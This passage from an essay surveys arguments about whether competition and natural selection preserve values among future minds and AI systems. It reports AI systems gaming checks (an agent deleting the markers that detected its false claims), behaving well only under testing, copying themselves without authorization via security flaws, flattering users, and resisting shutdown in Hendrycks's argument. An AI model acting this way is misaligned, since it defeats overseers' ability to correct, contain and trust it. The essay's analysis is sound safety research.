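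An AI that wants humans to live also has to protect them from rivals that don't care, which can threaten people with an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they need. Christiano adds that an AI which defines its goal as "whatever this person wants" has a second weakness, because a rival can change the person's mind instead of killing them. People could live in isolation, or even in cold storage until the danger had passed, but few would want to. Machines are vulnerable too, since they need power stations and chip factories, so it isn't certain which side has more to lose.

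Protecting values from drift is also a competitive disadvantage. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checks and accept any upgrade that makes it more productive. Storing goals accurately takes few resources, so most of this agent's advantage would come from the upgrades. But the advantage helps the lineage survive, not its original values. If a paperclip maximizer wins because it lets its descendants want anything, those descendants may not make paperclips.

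Persuasion could favour some values because of their content. Christiano suggests that it might be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, than to a subtle mixture of concerns. People who hold the mixture can copy the techniques used to spread the simple ideology, but they can't make their own message as simple. Persuasion needs only an audience, so this could matter long before minds can copy themselves.

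Finally, some agents may gain an advantage by not reflecting on what they do. Carlsmith imagines one that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering, though it would be horrified if it asked. Careful reflection could also take a very long time. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes philosophers and other writers who think humanity should spend centuries, or even a million years, working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as colonizing space. A civilization could claim territory first and reflect afterwards, which is why Christiano stresses flexible influence. But some decisions can't wait, such as whether to use a cruel method of expansion or a technology that might kill everyone.

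Christiano also considers threats, as in a case where 1% of agents will destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't copy this strategy, because they want the world to survive. Taylor's argument treats the future as a fixed total to divide, so it doesn't cover agents that can reduce the total.

One member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that many of these differences could help either side, since bad agents may also have scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith agreed that he had made the problem harder by choosing the rival. It would be astonishing if the assumption held against every possible set of values, but the most dangerous rival may never exist. There may not be one strongest type either, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. The outcome depends on which rivals arise and how much they control. Carlsmith still worries because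 agents can come to want power, growth or resources for their own sake, and competition would reward each step in that direction. Half-locusts might therefore appear first and become more locust-like over time.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

Competition can also destroy value when none of the competitors has an inherent advantage. Carlsmith thinks people often confuse this with the failures above. Suppose the utilitarian and the paperclip maximizer are dividing 100 galaxies. A side that races uses up 40% of whatever it gets, but it gets 90 galaxies if the other side doesn't race. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of resources each has left to use.

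| | Utilitarian | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Only the utilitarian races | 54 | 10 |
| Only the paperclip maximizer races | 10 | 54 |
| Both race | 30 | 30 |

Each agent does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 30 instead of 50. Arms races have the same structure. Both sides would prefer that neither raced, so an agreement could solve the problem if each could check that the other was complying and punish it if it wasn't. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic, partly because advanced technology may make promises easier to verify and enforce.

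Carlsmith thinks agreement can't solve the problem of locusts, because they value burning resources for its own sake. This is slightly too pessimistic. If a locust cares only about how much it consumes, racing gives it 50 galaxies and leaves the utilitarian with 30. Both would do better if the locust agreed to take 55 and the utilitarian kept the other 45 intact. The locust would still burn its share, and the deal would last only while it was unable to take more. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on locust-like agents, though he finds the powers needed to enforce them frightening.

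### Does patience protect other values?

The utilitarian's strategy depends on waiting, and Hanson has long argued that selection favours agents who can wait. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) told the Extropian list about two economics papers on this. In one, Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked which investors would end up with the most wealth if nobody added to it from outside. The winners were as patient as possible and held the most accurate beliefs. They also valued wealth logarithmically, meaning that doubling it was worth the same to them however rich they were.

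This kind of caution can help a lineage grow faster in the long run. Suppose a venture multiplies a stake by 2.5 in good years and by 0.3 in bad ones, and both are equally likely. The average return is 40%. But a lineage that staked everything every year would typically shrink by about 13% a year, because one good year and one bad one together multiply its wealth by 0.75. If it staked only half each year, it would typically grow by nearly 7% a year. Caution helps in this way when risks hit the whole lineage at once. If thousands of copies took separate gambles, the gains and losses would average out, and the lineage would do best by staking everything.

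The other paper, by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, dealt with sexual reproduction. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so in a stable population selection should make parents value the next generation half as much as their own. A descendant ten generations away would count for about a thousandth as much. For a mind that reproduces by copying, the tenth copy of a copy counts as much as the first. Hanson expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability). In a later post, he added that selection on ideas might favour even less patience than selection on genes. If an idea has only a 10% chance of reaching a future host, helping that host does little to spread the idea.

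In *Long Views Are Coming*, he welcomes patience. Predators plan for the length of a chase, farmers for a year and modern organizations for a few years. He expects competition to produce planners who look much further ahead and eventually dominate. That would end the neglect of the future, which he considers the biggest problem in the world today. If humans can't learn to plan that far ahead, he suggests freeing some organizations from close human control and letting selection reward those that plan best. He admits that he hesitates to create powerful organizations with preferences unlike ours, but he fears that refusing might mean neglecting the future for ever.

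Hanson also thinks a long view leaves less room for choice. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he observes that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and fall in love all day, as long as they don't walk off a cliff. Someone who cares about the next decade has to work, eat and keep their friends. Likewise, a firm with slightly high costs will probably survive the year but may not last decades. He complains that people who claim to take a long view mostly debate what they want and assume somebody will control the competition.

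Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) argues that our descendants will probably come to know, directly and abstractly, that they want more descendants. Bostrom thought people might evolve a direct desire for descendants if technology and society stopped changing. Hanson expects this even in environments that keep changing, because a simple goal would work better there than the jumble of habits and desires people have now. He thinks this holds for biological and artificial minds, and under any government that leaves room for selection. If a democracy decides who may reproduce, for example, selection favours those who are good at influencing it.

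In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) rejects the idea that evolution pulls everyone towards ruthless self-interest. He argues that people who want to fill the universe with happiness have as much reason to survive and gather resources as people who want to fill it with copies of themselves. He expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

Hanson's argument works well against a jumble of values, but less well against a utilitarian, whose goal is also simple and abstract, and who can work out that multiplying comes first. Hanson acknowledges that selection acts on values only through the behaviour they produce. A patient utilitarian and a mind that wants only descendants could behave identically for as long as the competition lasted, so selection would favour neither, and the same would be true of any other value that can be acted on later.

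Much of what people value has to happen now, such as time with their friends and a good life for the children they already have. Christiano considers a case where humans hold 99% of the world's resources but devote only a tenth of them to the long-term future, while an AI holds the other 1% and devotes all of it. If the humans set that tenth aside once and never touch it, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence over the long-term future instead of 1%. He thinks the humans might recover some of that influence by taxing savers.

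The result is much worse if they spend nine-tenths of their returns every year. With returns of 5%, their wealth grows by 0.5% a year and the AI's by 5%. The AI catches up after about a century, and after two centuries it has almost 99%. People who want to enjoy the present would therefore do better to put part of their wealth beyond their own reach. Even that might not be enough. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano's earlier essay, doubts that people with our values will have disproportionate influence even without fanatics to compete with.

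Selection can preserve a value that helps its holders multiply, but it neither preserves nor removes a value that an agent always postpones acting on, because that value has no effect on the competition. A postponed value would last only as long as the agent's descendants copied it faithfully and never decided to drop it.

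## Would competition produce values that humans recognise?

Nobody can postpone friendship, play or kindness until competition ends, so these values have to survive during it. Alexander (2014) argues in *Meditations on Moloch* that strong enough competition would eliminate them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disagreed in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He thinks harsh competition produced these values.

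### Moloch and slack

Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which an ancient demon stands for whatever has gone wrong with civilization. He uses it for situations where everyone follows their own incentives and gets a result that nobody wants. In one of his examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters their waste, nobody earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his off earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and have an incentive to do the same.

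Selection makes such traps harder to escape, because those who refuse to join in die out. Alexander imagines rats that reach an empty island and have time to make art. They breed until food runs short. One sect gives up art to search for food, and slightly fewer of its members starve. Eventually no rat makes art, and the survivors are still hungry because they all search equally hard.

Alexander lists four things that have held this process back:

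- Spare resources let creatures do things that don't help them compete, as when a dead whale sinks to the seabed and feeds the animals there for a while.
- Bodies have limits. Even a cruel slave owner gets less work from slaves who never sleep.
- Firms and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters.
- People can coordinate through laws, customs and friendships.

He expects technology to weaken the first three, for example by letting minds copy themselves until no spare resources are left, and he doubts that coordination could compensate.

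His later essay *Studies On Slack* (2020) discusses slack, meaning freedom from immediate competitive pressure, and compares evolution to water that collects in a small puddle when a much deeper pit lies just beyond a low rise. Perfectly intense competition eliminates any variant that is worse off now, even if its descendants would be far better off. If a useful organ requires two changes, and the first alone lowers fitness by 1% a generation, the share of the population with the first change halves about every 70 generations, so the second has to appear soon. A little slack could therefore help a lineage improve, as well as giving its members room for enjoyment.

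*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that real competition is never perfect. Companies sometimes merge instead of competing, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000. This is a fair criticism of Alexander's picture of the present, but it is less reassuring about uploads, because a market with thousands of interchangeable copies of each worker would come much closer to perfect competition than any market does now.

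### Kindness as a way to win

Millidge points out that humans evolved under the conditions Alexander fears. Most of our ancestors lived near subsistence, yet they loved their children and helped their friends. Bostrom likewise observes that Pleistocene people already danced and joked. Slack can't be the only reason such behaviour has survived.

Millidge argues that groups beat individuals. If everyone is fighting and a few people form an alliance, the alliance can defeat each of the others in turn, so selection favours dispositions that hold alliances together. Affection keeps friends helping each other through bad times, and anger makes people punish cheats. Millidge even defends envy, because it turns people against anyone who is becoming strong enough to ignore the rest. Play and curiosity help in another way, by making animals explore. Societies later turned these drives into ideas they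 could teach, such as honour, justice and charity.

He expects less from slack than Alexander does. Like Hanson in his writing on cultural drift, he thinks most changes make a working design worse unless selection corrects them.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) gives an example of how kindness can help the kind person survive. Two pairs of hunter-gatherers go foraging, and in each pair one person finds plenty and the other nothing. In the first pair, the lucky one shares and both live. In the second, the lucky one keeps everything and the other starves. When luck turns, the one who shared has a partner to feed her, but the one who kept everything dies because no one is left to help. Vallstrom thinks evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate.

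The lucky forager loses little by sharing food because she can eat only so much. Vallstrom predicts that people will cooperate more as they get richer, though the experiments he cites have mixed results. In some of them, people gave away a smaller share of larger sums and lied more readily when more money was at stake. Minds that can copy themselves might never have a surplus of this kind. An upload could run another copy of itself on every spare computer, so the last computer might add as much to its fitness as the first.

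### Is our own history good evidence?

Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that evolution's past success gives us good reason to expect it to keep leading in desirable directions. The name comes from Dr Pangloss, the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. He objects that this success may have been luck, and that even a reliable trend may not continue.

His argument about luck, first sketched in 2002, depends on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. Suppose that on 99.9% of planets with life, everything dies before any creature can wonder where it came from. Out of a million planets with life, observers would evolve on 1,000. If evolution nearly always succeeded, they might evolve on 900,000. In both cases, every observer would look back on an unbroken ascent from microbes to themselves. We therefore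 can't tell from our ascent which case we are in.

Some philosophers reply that our existence is evidence for the second case, because it contains 900 times as many inhabited planets. Bostrom rejects this reasoning in his work on observation selection effects because it would make us nearly certain of any theory that implied enough observers, however weak the other evidence for it.

Millidge's argument has the same weakness, since only creatures with values could point to themselves as proof that competition produces values. But he also notes that cooperation has evolved independently many times. This is better evidence, because our existence required only one lineage to succeed. Bostrom allows that a careful study of evolutionary history might overcome the selection effect. However, Millidge's examples of affection come mainly from pets and other mammals, and mammals inherited much of their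 capacity for emotion from ancestors they share with us. Ants and bees evolved cooperation separately, but they show little sign of friendship.

Bostrom's other objection is that the conditions that made kindness useful to animals might not hold among posthumans. This objection would apply even if kindness had been certain to evolve.

### Why one type need not take over

In Alexander's example, the rats all end up alike. Millidge offers plankton as a counterexample. The ocean contains an enormous variety of them, even though they live by photosynthesis in water that looks much the same everywhere. If competition always produced a single winner, one kind of plankton should have eliminated the rest long ago.

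He attributes this mainly to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When one species becomes abundant, others gain by specializing in attacking it or competing with it, which reduces its advantage and lets species with different strategies do better. Also, no organism can be good at everything, because energy used for one ability is unavailable for another.

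The earlier model of types A and B shows the effect. B had a constant advantage of one percentage point and took over. Suppose instead that the advantage shrinks as B spreads and vanishes when B makes up a quarter of the population:

d*x*/d*t* = 0.01(1 − 4*x*) *x* (1 − *x*).

B's share now climbs from 1% to 25% and stops. If an accident pushes it above that, it falls back. Both types survive indefinitely without anyone protecting them.

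Plankton are an imperfect test of this idea because their diversity may have another cause. The ecologist G. E. Hutchinson, who drew attention to the puzzle in 1961, suggested that conditions in the water change before any species can finish eliminating the others. Frequency dependence can also favour common types. In the case that Bratus and colleagues analysed, these types multiply faster and the early leader wins. Software minds might be subject to both effects. An attacker who found a flaw in a common design could break into every copy, which would favour rare designs. But the pressure for standard modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario would favour common ones.

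Variety also doesn't guarantee value. As Millidge says, plankton presumably have no values, and an economy could contain a million kinds of unconscious machine.

### When cooperation pays

In a single encounter, cooperation often loses. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two selfish players both defect, so they end up with 1 point each instead of 3. The race between the utilitarian and the paperclip maximizer had the same structure.

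Repetition can change this. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one. (The same formula applies if the game is certain to continue but players value each round at δ times the one before.) Suppose a player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Against such a player, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting from the start brings 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

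3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. The table gives the threshold for other responses to defection.

| What happens after a defection | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | Average length of such a game |
|---|---|---|
| The victim never cooperates again | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| The victim copies the other player's last move | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| The victim never cooperates again, but notices only one defection in ten | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
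| The victim's retaliation leaves the defector with 4 points a round | None | None |

Cooperation is thus quite easy to sustain between players who meet often and notice cheating. In the last row it is impossible, however patient the players are, because exploiting a weak player who can't retaliate effectively yields 4 points every round, while cooperating yields 3.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. Both have reason to defect in that round because nothing follows it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

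Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Tit-for-tat won, and won again in a larger tournament whose entrants knew the first result. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it earned the highest total by getting many opponents to cooperate. Millidge recommends a forgiving version, which sometimes overlooks a defection so that one mistake doesn't start endless retaliation. He overstates the case by calling this the optimal strategy, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. For example, a lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors scores slightly worse than they do.

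Repetition can also sustain unpleasant outcomes. According to the folk theorem in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for each of them than the worst the others could impose. Alexander describes a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule but follows it for fear of punishment.

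Nintil replies that somebody would confide in their family, who would agree not to kill one another for breaking the rule, and that the rule would collapse as more households did the same. That is plausible for humans, who can talk in private to people they trust. Minds that could read each other's thoughts couldn't make such agreements in secret, so they might find bad rules as hard to break as good ones.

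### Would copied and artificial minds qualify?

Millidge names six conditions under which he would expect humanlike values to evolve.

Alliances can restrain only those they can defeat, so power must be roughly equal. Millidge points out that the most powerful mind may still be weaker than all the others combined. Uploads of ordinary people would start out nearly equal, but those who owned more hardware could run faster or make more copies of themselves, and copies of one person would already form an alliance. Differences between artificial minds might be greater still, especially if some could redesign themselves.

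Uploads would have plenty to trade because they would inherit the variety of human wants. Millidge worries that an AI that cared only about paperclips would have little to offer one that cared only about staplers, but they could still share factories, and both would lose by going to war. There are probably small gains from trade between any minds that would lose a lot by fighting.

An upload could defect by sending a copy to commit a crime, or by deleting its own memory of having committed one. Others could respond by punishing the whole lineage. Millidge thinks monitoring of artificial minds might become so good that they couldn't cheat. Much of human morality deals with cheating and might then disappear, which he suspects could be a good thing.

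Competition could favour cooperation among software minds, because they could remember every betrayal and live long enough to keep dealing with each other almost indefinitely. But a reputation is useful only if it still describes the mind that bears it, and minds may edit themselves between meetings. A copy of an upload made for an hour's work would also know when its last interaction would be. It would have reason to behave well only if it cared what happened afterwards to the other copies of the same person.

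Artificial minds meet the condition of communication more easily than humans do, because they could send each other their internal states instead of describing them in words. Minds of different designs would still need a way to translate those states.

Millidge thinks rules such as "don't steal" summarise what is usually in a person's interest, so people with limited computing power don't have to work out each case. A mind with enough computing power could drop the rules and calculate when it would gain most by cheating. Uploaded human minds would begin with human limits. More powerful minds might escape those limits, although their rivals would also be cleverer and therefore harder to predict.

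A commenter on Millidge's talk made a more serious criticism of the last condition. A rule learned because it is useful lasts only as long as it stays useful. Children learn to ask their parents for lifts, and stop when they can drive. Caring about a friend for the friend's own sake is different, because evolution built it in and people don't drop it when circumstances change. Artificial minds might cooperate by habit or calculation without ever caring about each other.

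Competition might still favour real concern if others can detect it. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as guilt and love help people because they make promises believable. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer partner than someone who merely expects to be caught. Minds that could inspect each other's motives could choose partners on this basis much more reliably than humans can. But they might just as well choose partners with a built-in command to keep agreements, which would serve the same purpose without affection.

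### Minds that merge

Millidge suggests that artificial minds might not need to trade or trust each other, because they could combine. A commenter explains how this could benefit both sides. A mind that wants paperclips and has 99% of the bargaining power could merge with one that wants staples, and the merged mind would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Both would avoid a damaging conflict, and neither would have to trust the other to keep an agreement.

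Millidge hopes that a growing group of merged minds would have to offer values that many minds could accept, since few would join one devoted to making paperclips. He compares this to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs form large and successful societies. But the most powerful minds have the most weight in the bargaining, so the shared values could easily leave out anyone who brought nothing to the merger.

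The speed of light limits how far minds could merge. A signal would take minutes to cross a mind spread around a star, and more than eight years to travel to the nearest star system and back. Any mind that wanted to act in both systems would have to send a successor and rely on its loyalty. Trust would therefore remain useful between star systems, even if it became unnecessary within them.

### Kindness to whom?

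Like More's case for benevolence, Millidge's account explains kindness only towards those who can help or retaliate. Humans evolved under the conditions it describes, and one commenter on the talk found their treatment of other animals discouraging. People feel for animals, but they still farm billions of them in poor conditions. Posthumans could likewise be kind to one another and still treat humans as humans treat chickens.

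Another commenter, echoing Bostrom's point about companies, thinks a world containing only corporations would be dead, however well they kept their agreements. Millidge himself appears to have replied in the discussion, granting that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that the cooperation it favours might not include humans. He suggests connecting human brains directly to the machines so that people could take part. That would help only if augmented humans could contribute something that the machines couldn't produce more cheaply.

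In *Value is Fragile*, written for Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one, and implies that even this could be disastrous. A mind without boredom might repeat a single perfect experience until the end of time. One that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to might enjoy the sensation of making discoveries without making any. A third might make real discoveries but lack the consciousness to enjoy them.

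*Complexity of value*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, compares preserving most but not all human values to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like your friend. Whether the comparison holds depends on how values combine. Suppose we score ten features of a future from 0 to 1. If the future's worth is the average of those scores, losing one feature lowers it by at most 0.1, but if its worth is their product, a single zero makes it worthless. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since nobody can benefit from a world that nobody experiences, but wrong for music, because a world of affectionate, curious people without music would still be worth a great deal. Yudkowsky says only that some losses would remove all of a future's value.

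*In Praise of Boredom* picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these three. This makes Millidge's case easier to make, since competition would not have to reproduce human values in full. It remains just as uncertain whether competition would preserve consciousness. Cooperation among equals gives some reason to expect sympathy, or at least behaviour that resembles it.

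It is more doubtful that competition would produce boredom. Any successful mind has to explore, but Yudkowsky argues that most would do so only until further searching stopped helping, and then repeat the best thing they had found. He thinks humans want novelty for its own sake because of the peculiar way we evolved. His argument works best for a mind without rivals, because competitors keep changing what works, and a mind that stopped exploring would fall behind. But if technology stopped improving and everyone settled into stable strategies, competition would no longer discourage repetition, and only minds that disliked repeating themselves would still look for something new.

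## Is selection already acting on AI systems?

Most of Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom's arguments about selection concern uploads, which still don't exist. AI systems already exist in large numbers, and people copy them every day. But the argument changes for AI, because companies train and test these systems and decide how many copies to run. Anyone who expects selection to shape them has to explain why the companies wouldn't stop it.

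### Why selfish systems might spread

Hendrycks (2023), director of the Center for AI Safety, answers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI developers are competing too. He first argues that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Systems vary because companies, armies and individual users want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, reuse training data and copy one another's methods. Some systems spread further than others because more people buy or imitate them.

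Few people dispute that AI systems meet the conditions for selection, but this proves little, since web browsers, one of Hendrycks's own examples, meet them too. He also needs to show that selection will favour selfish systems, by which he means systems that behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. Like Carlsmith, he thinks scruples are a disadvantage, since an AI told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one forbidden to break it. A company will also find it harder to switch off an AI that runs half its operations than one it uses now and then, so the AI it relies on more will tend to last longer.

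He expects people to hand over more decisions as AI becomes cheaper and more reliable, because companies that insist on checking everything will lose to those that don't. Once AI systems design their successors, a generation could last only minutes, and human intentions would matter progressively less. Some systems might rewrite their own goals to make propagation itself the aim, which would make them fitness maximizers in Bostrom's sense.

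Hendrycks accepts that AI systems might evolve to cooperate with one another but, like the commenters who criticized Millidge, he doubts that they would cooperate with humans once we had nothing to offer in return. Kinship wouldn't help either, since humans are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and we still give cows little protection.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly, and often counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts an AI that helps people develop cleverer but less interpretable AI. Selfish behaviour in this sense is already common, and customers may gladly pay for it. But the worst outcomes he describes require AI that resists its owners, and evidence about automation doesn't show that selection favours such resistance.

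Hendrycks proposes several safeguards because he doesn't trust any single remedy. He suggests that developers give AI systems a simulated parliament of moral views instead of one fixed goal, add a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and learn to inspect the systems' inner workings. AI systems with different goals could unite against any that sought power, though he admits that they might also unite against humans. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and to withhold legal rights from it for several decades so that humans keep control over which systems spread. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". He argues that this would do the most good because competition weakens all the other safeguards.

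### Breeding AI

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI meets the minimal conditions for selection, but point out that dogs do too. People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience and often killed the aggressive ones, so selection produced docile animals. They think the traits selection favours depend on who controls reproduction. Selection usually makes wild animals selfish because nobody chooses which of them breed. But companies choose which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they have reasons to prefer helpful and obedient ones.

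Hendrycks expects competition to override such preferences. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete too, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison is most convincing for dangers to the customer. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, but a company may profit if its AI deceives other people, and then only the law or bad publicity would select against the deception.

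Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, as the two philosophers acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill.

AI developers, like breeders, can select only for what they can observe, and an AI that recognises a test might behave well until it is over. Boudry and Friederich think this threatens to make the Darwinian argument circular, because an AI would have to be selfish already to want to hide its selfishness. But selection need not explain how the first selfish systems arose. If training occasionally produces some by accident, testing affects which of them survive.

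Suppose that out of a million candidate systems, 10,000 misbehave openly and 1,000 misbehave only when nobody is checking. Each round of testing removes 95% of the open offenders and 20% of the hidden ones. After two rounds, 25 open offenders and 640 hidden ones are left. Domestication has worked in the sense that there are 94% fewer bad systems, but nearly all the remaining ones misbehave only when nobody is checking.

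### What would make it natural selection

Boudry and Friederich think blind selection could take over if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. The copies would also have to differ in heritable ways, and the process would have to run for many generations. A system's success would then depend on finding hardware and escaping deletion, regardless of what people wanted.

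The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think selection may soon act on AI systems. Their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. The table compares three ways of copying AI in 2026. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model.

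| | Models that only their developer can copy | Models that anyone can download | Systems that copy themselves without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes copies | The developer | Anyone with suitable hardware | The systems |
| What passes on | Identical weights within a version; data, methods and sometimes weights between versions | The weights, with any changes users make | Weights, instructions and tools |
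| What helps them spread | Test scores, price and customers' approval | The same, plus whatever each user wants | Finding hardware and avoiding removal |
| Evidence so far | Everyday use | Everyday use | Experiments |

Successive versions of an AI model can inherit traits that nobody chose, because developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one produced. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model trained on lists of numbers generated by another model can acquire that model's preference for owls, provided both started from the same base model. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. A trait could therefore persist across versions without developers ever noticing it.

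Users also reward traits that developers don't want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered people too much. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings had partly caused the flattery. In August the company removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, then restored it after complaints from people who had grown attached to it. Their attachment kept the model in service until February 2026, as Hendrycks might have predicted, but OpenAI still made every decision to keep or withdraw it.

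The disputed case is models that anyone can download. Müller and colleagues argue that when so many people copy and alter a model for different purposes, the result is more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that thousands of people with different aims also bred medieval crops and dogs, and that varied aims make it less likely that one selfish type will take over. He is right that altering models in this way is still breeding, but people with otherwise different aims may all want more capable AI.

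Müller and colleagues think this shared preference undermines the comparison with farm animals. A cow with tastier milk is no better at escaping, whereas a more intelligent AI may be. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak reassurance, since a chess program can only play chess.

In 2025, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI models had many of the separate skills needed to copy themselves but could not yet combine them into a credible threat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite a later experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting security flaws. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

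Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. He thinks defenders would contain them much as they contain computer viruses, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt them down. Müller and colleagues compare containment to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill all of them. If each copy of an AI system becomes ten every week and defenders delete 92% of them, the population shrinks by a fifth each week. But if defenders can delete only 88% of a variant that is slightly harder to catch, that variant grows by a fifth each week. Defenders would therefore have to keep improving their methods, as they do against computer viruses.

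It is also hard to say when selection on AI systems stops being breeding. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say regulators need a reproducible way to measure how evolvable AI deployments are before deciding which to control.

### Selecting language models over generations

Researchers have run small selection experiments on language-model agents, AI systems that can act on their own over many steps. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, one member of each pair can give units to the other, who receives twice the amount given. A gift of 5 leaves the donor with 5 and the recipient with 20, so the pair is richer but the donor has fallen behind. After the final round, the richer half survive to the next generation, and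 new agents learn from their strategies. Giving little seems to be an advantage, but it is limited because agents can see how others have behaved and give less to those who gave little.

Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated most and ended up richest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups became richer still. Results varied between runs even with the same model, so small differences at the start may have had large effects.

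In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments where successful players multiplied between phases. The models also faced classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile conditions, with disastrous results. Anthropic's models were the quickest to forgive.

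In both experiments the models' weights stayed fixed, so only strategies or the number of players of each type changed. Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which agents rewrite their own code. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it produce a modified version and tests the result. After 80 rounds, the success rate on a test of fixing software bugs had risen from 20% to 50%, though the underlying language model had not changed. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that it is still breeding, because humans chose the tests.

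He is right, but the experiment also shows how breeding can go wrong. In a separate trial, the researchers rewarded agents that stopped falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent scored well by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. This took far fewer generations than Boudry thinks selfishness would need to evolve, and the agent did not have to want to survive.

### Could humans and AI become one organism?

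Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, warns that AI could begin one in which it replaces or dominates humans, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider a merger instead. They compare it to the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe joined and eventually reproduced as one. If people came to depend deeply enough on AI, selection might act on the combination.

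Even if people depended on AI, selection could act on the human-AI combinations only if they differed from one another and children inherited the AI part as well as their parents' genes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that this inheritance could happen if people copied algorithms from parents' devices to their children's.

Users' family size currently has little effect on which AI systems spread. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, and companies replace those models many times within a human generation. A child of heavy users will grow up with whatever AI is on the market at the time. Even if people who used one kind of AI had larger families, that would not make it more common in the next generation.

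*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2025) describes another route that fits the present better, in which a central AI shapes humans without reproducing alongside them. Such an AI would be part of the human environment, like contraception, and could change which human genes spread. Rainey does not predict a merger, but according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, he sets out in a 2026 paper how biologists could recognise one.

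### When institutions stop needing people

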